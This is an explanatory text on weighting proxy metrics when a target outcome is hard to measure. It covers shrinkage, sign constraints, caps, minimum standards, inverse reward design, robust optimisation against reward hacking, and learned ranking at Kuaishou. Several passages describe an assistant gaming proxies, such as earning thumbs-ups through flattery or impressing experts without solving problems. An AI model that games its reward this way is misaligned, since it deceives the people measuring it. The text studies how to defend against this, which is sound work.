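Shrinkage means pulling an estimate towards a value chosen beforehand. For one standardised proxy, the formula is

combined weight = (m × hand-set weight + n × fitted weight) / (m + n)

Here n is the number of outcome labels, and m is the prior strength, the number of labels that the firm considers the manager's judgement to be worth. Suppose the manager gives thumbs-ups a weight of 0.4, but they have stopped tracking solved problems and new labels put the weight at 0.05. The combined weight depends heavily on m:

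| Prior strength | After 50 labels | After 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

At 25 phone calls a month, collecting 400 labels takes 16 months. With a prior strength of 100, the weight on a nearly useless signal would take over five months to halve.

The same prior helps if thumbs-ups still work. If the true weight is 0.4, about one in 40 samples of 50 labels would give an estimate below 0.15 through sampling error alone. A prior strength of 100 would keep the combined weight at about 0.32 in that case.

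The choice of m is a claim about how wrong the manager could be. With normally distributed errors, an m of 100 means she is about 95% sure that the right weight is between 0.2 and 0.6. A true weight of 0.05 is 3.5 standard deviations from her guess, so she has almost ruled out the failure in advance. The firm can check for this problem by comparing the two weights before averaging them. After 50 labels, the gap of 0.35 is about twice its expected standard deviation, which is a good reason to reduce m.

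With several proxies, the analyst can choose the weights that minimise

average squared error + (m/n) × sum of (weight − hand-set weight)²

Suppose the manager gave the expert check and thumbs-ups a weight of 0.42 each before thumbs-ups failed. With m at 100 and labels that match the true correlations, the composite's correlation with the outcome rises from 0.40 to 0.49 after 50 labels and to 0.60 after 400. A full refit on ideal data would reach 0.62.

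### Signs, caps and minimum standards

A manager who doesn't trust her exact weights may still be confident about their signs. She can fit the weights to the data but require each one to be zero or positive. This stops a refit from rewarding the assistant for losing thumbs-ups, as the weight of −0.14 would have done in the flattery example.

The limit can also hide harm. If raising clicks drives customers away, the right weight on clicks is negative, but the restricted fit will set it to zero, as it would for a harmless but useless metric. The analyst should also run the unrestricted fit and investigate any clearly negative weight with an experiment.

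Capping a proxy's weight limits the damage it can do if someone games it. But if the cap applies to the proxy's share of the total weight, the rest has to go to other proxies, including bad ones. Suppose the firm allows no proxy more than 60% of the total. Before the failure this changes nothing, because the expert check has 58%. After the failure, the cap forces 40% of the weight onto thumbs-ups, and the composite's correlation with the outcome is 0.47, compared with 0.60 for the expert check alone. Capping the size of each weight instead avoids this, because the other weights don't have to rise.

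With minimum standards, the firm first rejects any version of its assistant that falls below a set level on some metric, then ranks the rest by the composite. In the earlier swing-weighting example, version Q beat version P although Q's average expert mark was 78 and P's was 86. If the manager requires a mark of at least 80, the firm ships P, however quick and popular Q is.

A minimum standard rules out any version that falls below it, however well that version does on other measures. That is reasonable when the version makes a dangerous error, but less so when it narrowly misses with a mark of 79.9, and the composite won't show how much the firm loses by rejecting it. The standard also depends on a proxy, so the assistant will pass if it learns to impress the expert without solving problems.

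*ACT* (2025) describes a recommender system that builds minimum standards into the search for weights. Its designers divide the objectives into groups and try a grid of weights for each group. The system uses offline estimates to find the combinations that satisfy all the group's guardrails (limits on how far important metrics may move), then picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. It repeats the search regularly, for example every day, so the weights can adapt to changes in users' behaviour while the guardrails people set stay the same.

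### Treating a hand-written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design starts from the idea that a designer's weights are a good guide only to the situations she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the training environment. In symbols,

probability of writing a reward ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

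The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around to give the probability of each possible set of true weights, w:

probability of w ∝ prior probability of w × e^(β × value of the training behaviour under w) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the same exponential term for every reward the designer could have written. Without it, weights that made all behaviour look good would have an unfair advantage. Calculating Z(w) exactly requires finding the best behaviour for every possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one approximation, the robot treats the written reward as if the designer had given β demonstrations of good behaviour. A higher β therefore has much the same effect as a higher prior strength in shrinkage.

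Suppose a designer who hasn't thought about lava writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass. The training map has no lava, so lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 would all produce the same training behaviour. If the three weights were equally likely to be right before the designer wrote the reward, they are still equally likely afterwards, even if the written reward gives lava a weight of 0.

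The robot now meets lava, and each step costs it 1 point. The direct route takes four steps and touches lava once, while the detour takes seven. If the robot averages over the three possible weights, the direct route scores −4 and the detour −7, so it walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the route with the best worst case:

best route = the one with the highest value of (lowest reward under any plausible w)

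The direct route's worst case is −14, so the robot takes the detour.

The worst-case rule needs a reference point because adding the same constant to a feature for every option can change which option has the best worst case, though not which has the best average. Of the three reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average behaviour in training worked best. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also more reliable than taking it over a whole route, probably because they had only a limited sample of plausible weights.

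"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid world, where 5% of the test map was lava, and counted how often the robot entered it. In one version, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every terrain in training. On the test map, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, much as a flattering answer can get a thumbs-up from users but a low mark from experts. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer would have trusted, so it went to a target that both recognised.

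With this method, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had simple terrain indicators. The method also helped when the robot had only 50 noisy measurements and no lava indicator. It did less well when the written reward relied on a classifier that first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. Those labels aren't a weighted sum of the measurements, so the robot had more difficulty finding weights that explained the training behaviour and judging how uncertain those weights were.

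No human designers took part in the tests of inverse reward design; the researchers supplied the written rewards themselves. Real designers may not meet the method's main assumption, and it would then treat mistakes like those in the Hungry Thirsty experiment as evidence of what the designers wanted. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe. A robot that avoids unfamiliar things will also avoid good ones, such as a giant pot of gold.

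Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask the designer more questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes up this idea and again assumes that the designer picks a reward that works well in training. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) continues the work and describes several cautious planning rules, including one that favors actions whose reward varies little across the plausible weights.

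### Preparing for the worst reward that fits the evidence

A firm can also define the plausible rewards by how well the proxy tracks the target outcome. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume only that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the assistant before training. They then train the system to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this assumption.

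With rewards measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, the worst case is

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is the trained system's average proxy score. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues prove that the true reward improves by at least this amount if the assumption holds and the system does only things that the reference policy sometimes did.

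For example, suppose half of users gave a thumbs-up before training, and thumbs-ups had a correlation of 0.5 with solved problems. An assistant that always gets a thumbs-up has P = 1. If it gives the same mix of answers that used to earn thumbs-ups, D is 1 and the outcome improves by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If it instead gives only one kind of answer, which made up a quarter of all the old answers and always got a thumbs-up, D is 3 and the outcome could fall by as much as 0.72 standard deviations. That kind of answer might be flattery, and the old correlation can't rule this out. The outcome is guaranteed to improve only if the new answers are spread over kinds that made up at least 43% of the old ones.

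Liu and colleagues compared this max-min method with ORPO, which trains on the proxy itself and penalises moving away from the reference policy. They used five simulated tasks. In one of them, a small language model supplied the proxy reward and a much larger one supplied the true reward.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
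| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −28 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The worst-case figures leave out behaviour that the reference policy never showed. Max-min had better worst-case figures in every task, as expected of a method that trains for the worst case. Its caution reduced the true reward by 25% in traffic control, 27% in watering tomatoes and 35% in the language-model task. In the pandemic task, however, ORPO did worse than the reference policy and max-min didn't. Max-min's worst-case figures are all negative, so the theorem did not guarantee an improvement in any of the five tasks, even though the true reward did improve.

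The results also depend heavily on r. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case score. In traffic control, seven of the nine values produced a policy worse than the reference policy. Choosing r this way is also questionable, because r is supposed to describe the proxy, and picking the value that scores best doesn't make the guarantee true.

Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from cases where both rewards are known, so the support firm still needs outcome labels. If it measured a correlation of 0.5 in 300 phone calls, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.41 to 0.58, and a cautious firm would use 0.41.

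A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. This rules out many implausible rewards and shows which weights would do the most damage. In traffic control, the distance between vehicles had the largest worst-case weight, so a designer might check that part of the proxy first. But the narrower assumption left the policy vulnerable to features missing from its training. When Liu and colleagues evaluated it on such features, its worst case fell from 0.20 to −0.12 in traffic control and from 0.65 to −0.17 in the pandemic task.

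A firm can apply the same caution to sampling error when it fits weights to a north star. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) set ranking weights at the social media company ShareChat by choosing those with the highest lower bound on the north star. Suppose one set of weights has an estimated gain of 1.0% with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, and another has a gain of 0.7% with a standard error of 0.2 points. Their 95% lower bounds are −0.3% and 0.4%, so the firm should choose the second set. Jeunen and colleagues found that the usual normal approximation makes such bounds too optimistic, so they add a correction.

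### Replacing a hand-tuned formula at Kuaishou

The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has replaced hand-tuned ranking formulas with learned models. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the change in Kuaishou's main feed. The old formula multiplied functions of each video's predicted watch time, clicks and other responses, and staff set the functions and their parameters by hand. The new model, EMER, compares about 500 candidate videos at once and gives each a score.

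EMER learns partly from what users did. A video that got several kinds of positive feedback should rank above one that got a single kind, which should rank above one that got none. It also learns to agree with the existing predictions of watch time, likes, comments and so on. Each prediction has its own weight in training:

weight = previous model's ranking performance / current model's ranking performance

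If performance on likes falls from 0.80 to 0.76, their weight becomes 1.05. The rule sets weights based on progress, so it can't detect when likes have stopped reflecting satisfaction.

The table gives the changes relative to the old formula in online tests. The last two columns are for versions of EMER with one part removed, tested in the first setting.

| Measure | EMER, first setting | EMER, second setting | Fixed training weights | No watch-time correction |
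|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-day user lifetime | +0.20% | +0.13% | – | – |
| Watch time | +1.54% | +2.28% | +1.69% | +1.41% |
| Likes | +0.44% | −0.27% | −1.49% | −1.65% |
| Comments | +0.70% | +0.64% | −7.41% | −6.66% |
| Shares | +0.33% | +1.04% | −8.09% | −10.83% |

Adaptive weights prevented large falls in comments and shares and, He and colleagues report, beat every set of fixed weights the team tuned by hand. But a correction that people devised mattered about as much. The team had noticed that models which ranked interactions better offline produced fewer of them online, because a long video attracts more interactions than a short one but uses up more of the user's time. If a user has 20 seconds, one 20-second video with an 80% chance of an interaction gives 0.8 expected interactions, while a 10-second video at 70% and a 5-second video at 40% give 1.1 in only 15 seconds. The team therefore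 divided each predicted interaction by predicted watch time.

These tests are good evidence that the whole system increased engagement, but they don't isolate the effect of learned weights, because Kuaishou also replaced the formula with a much more flexible model. The company didn't fit the model to long-term retention, although it measured seven-day lifetime afterwards.

People still decided which signals to use, how to measure ranking performance and what counted as satisfaction. Counting kinds of positive feedback treats a like and a share as equally good, so the training data still contains a form of equal weighting.

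*Pantheon* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaced another formula staff had adjusted for years, in Kuaishou's live-streaming service. The system compares a trial model with the current one. If the trial model is better on every objective, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the system slightly raises the training weight of the objective with the largest gap and tries again. People chose the objectives and this rule, and every weight has to stay positive.

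The number of users who clicked on a live stream rose by 0.5% to 1.7% in four online tests. In the test with the largest rise, Kuaishou also showed 1.9% more live streams, which may explain much of the gain. The learned model mostly kept the formula's order of priorities, judging by how closely the final scores tracked each prediction, but follows moved slightly ahead of likes.

On other platforms, people have kept doing more of the tuning. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a model that replaced a heuristic formula and aims for long-term user satisfaction. Fixed weights on its secondary objectives produced unstable trade-offs, so its designers switched to constraints and tuned their weights in live experiments. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) reports that Instagram tunes its feed's weights continuously. Each term studied had to pass a launch review against a full set of metrics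 and guardrails, and staff have since retested it by boosting it and removing it.
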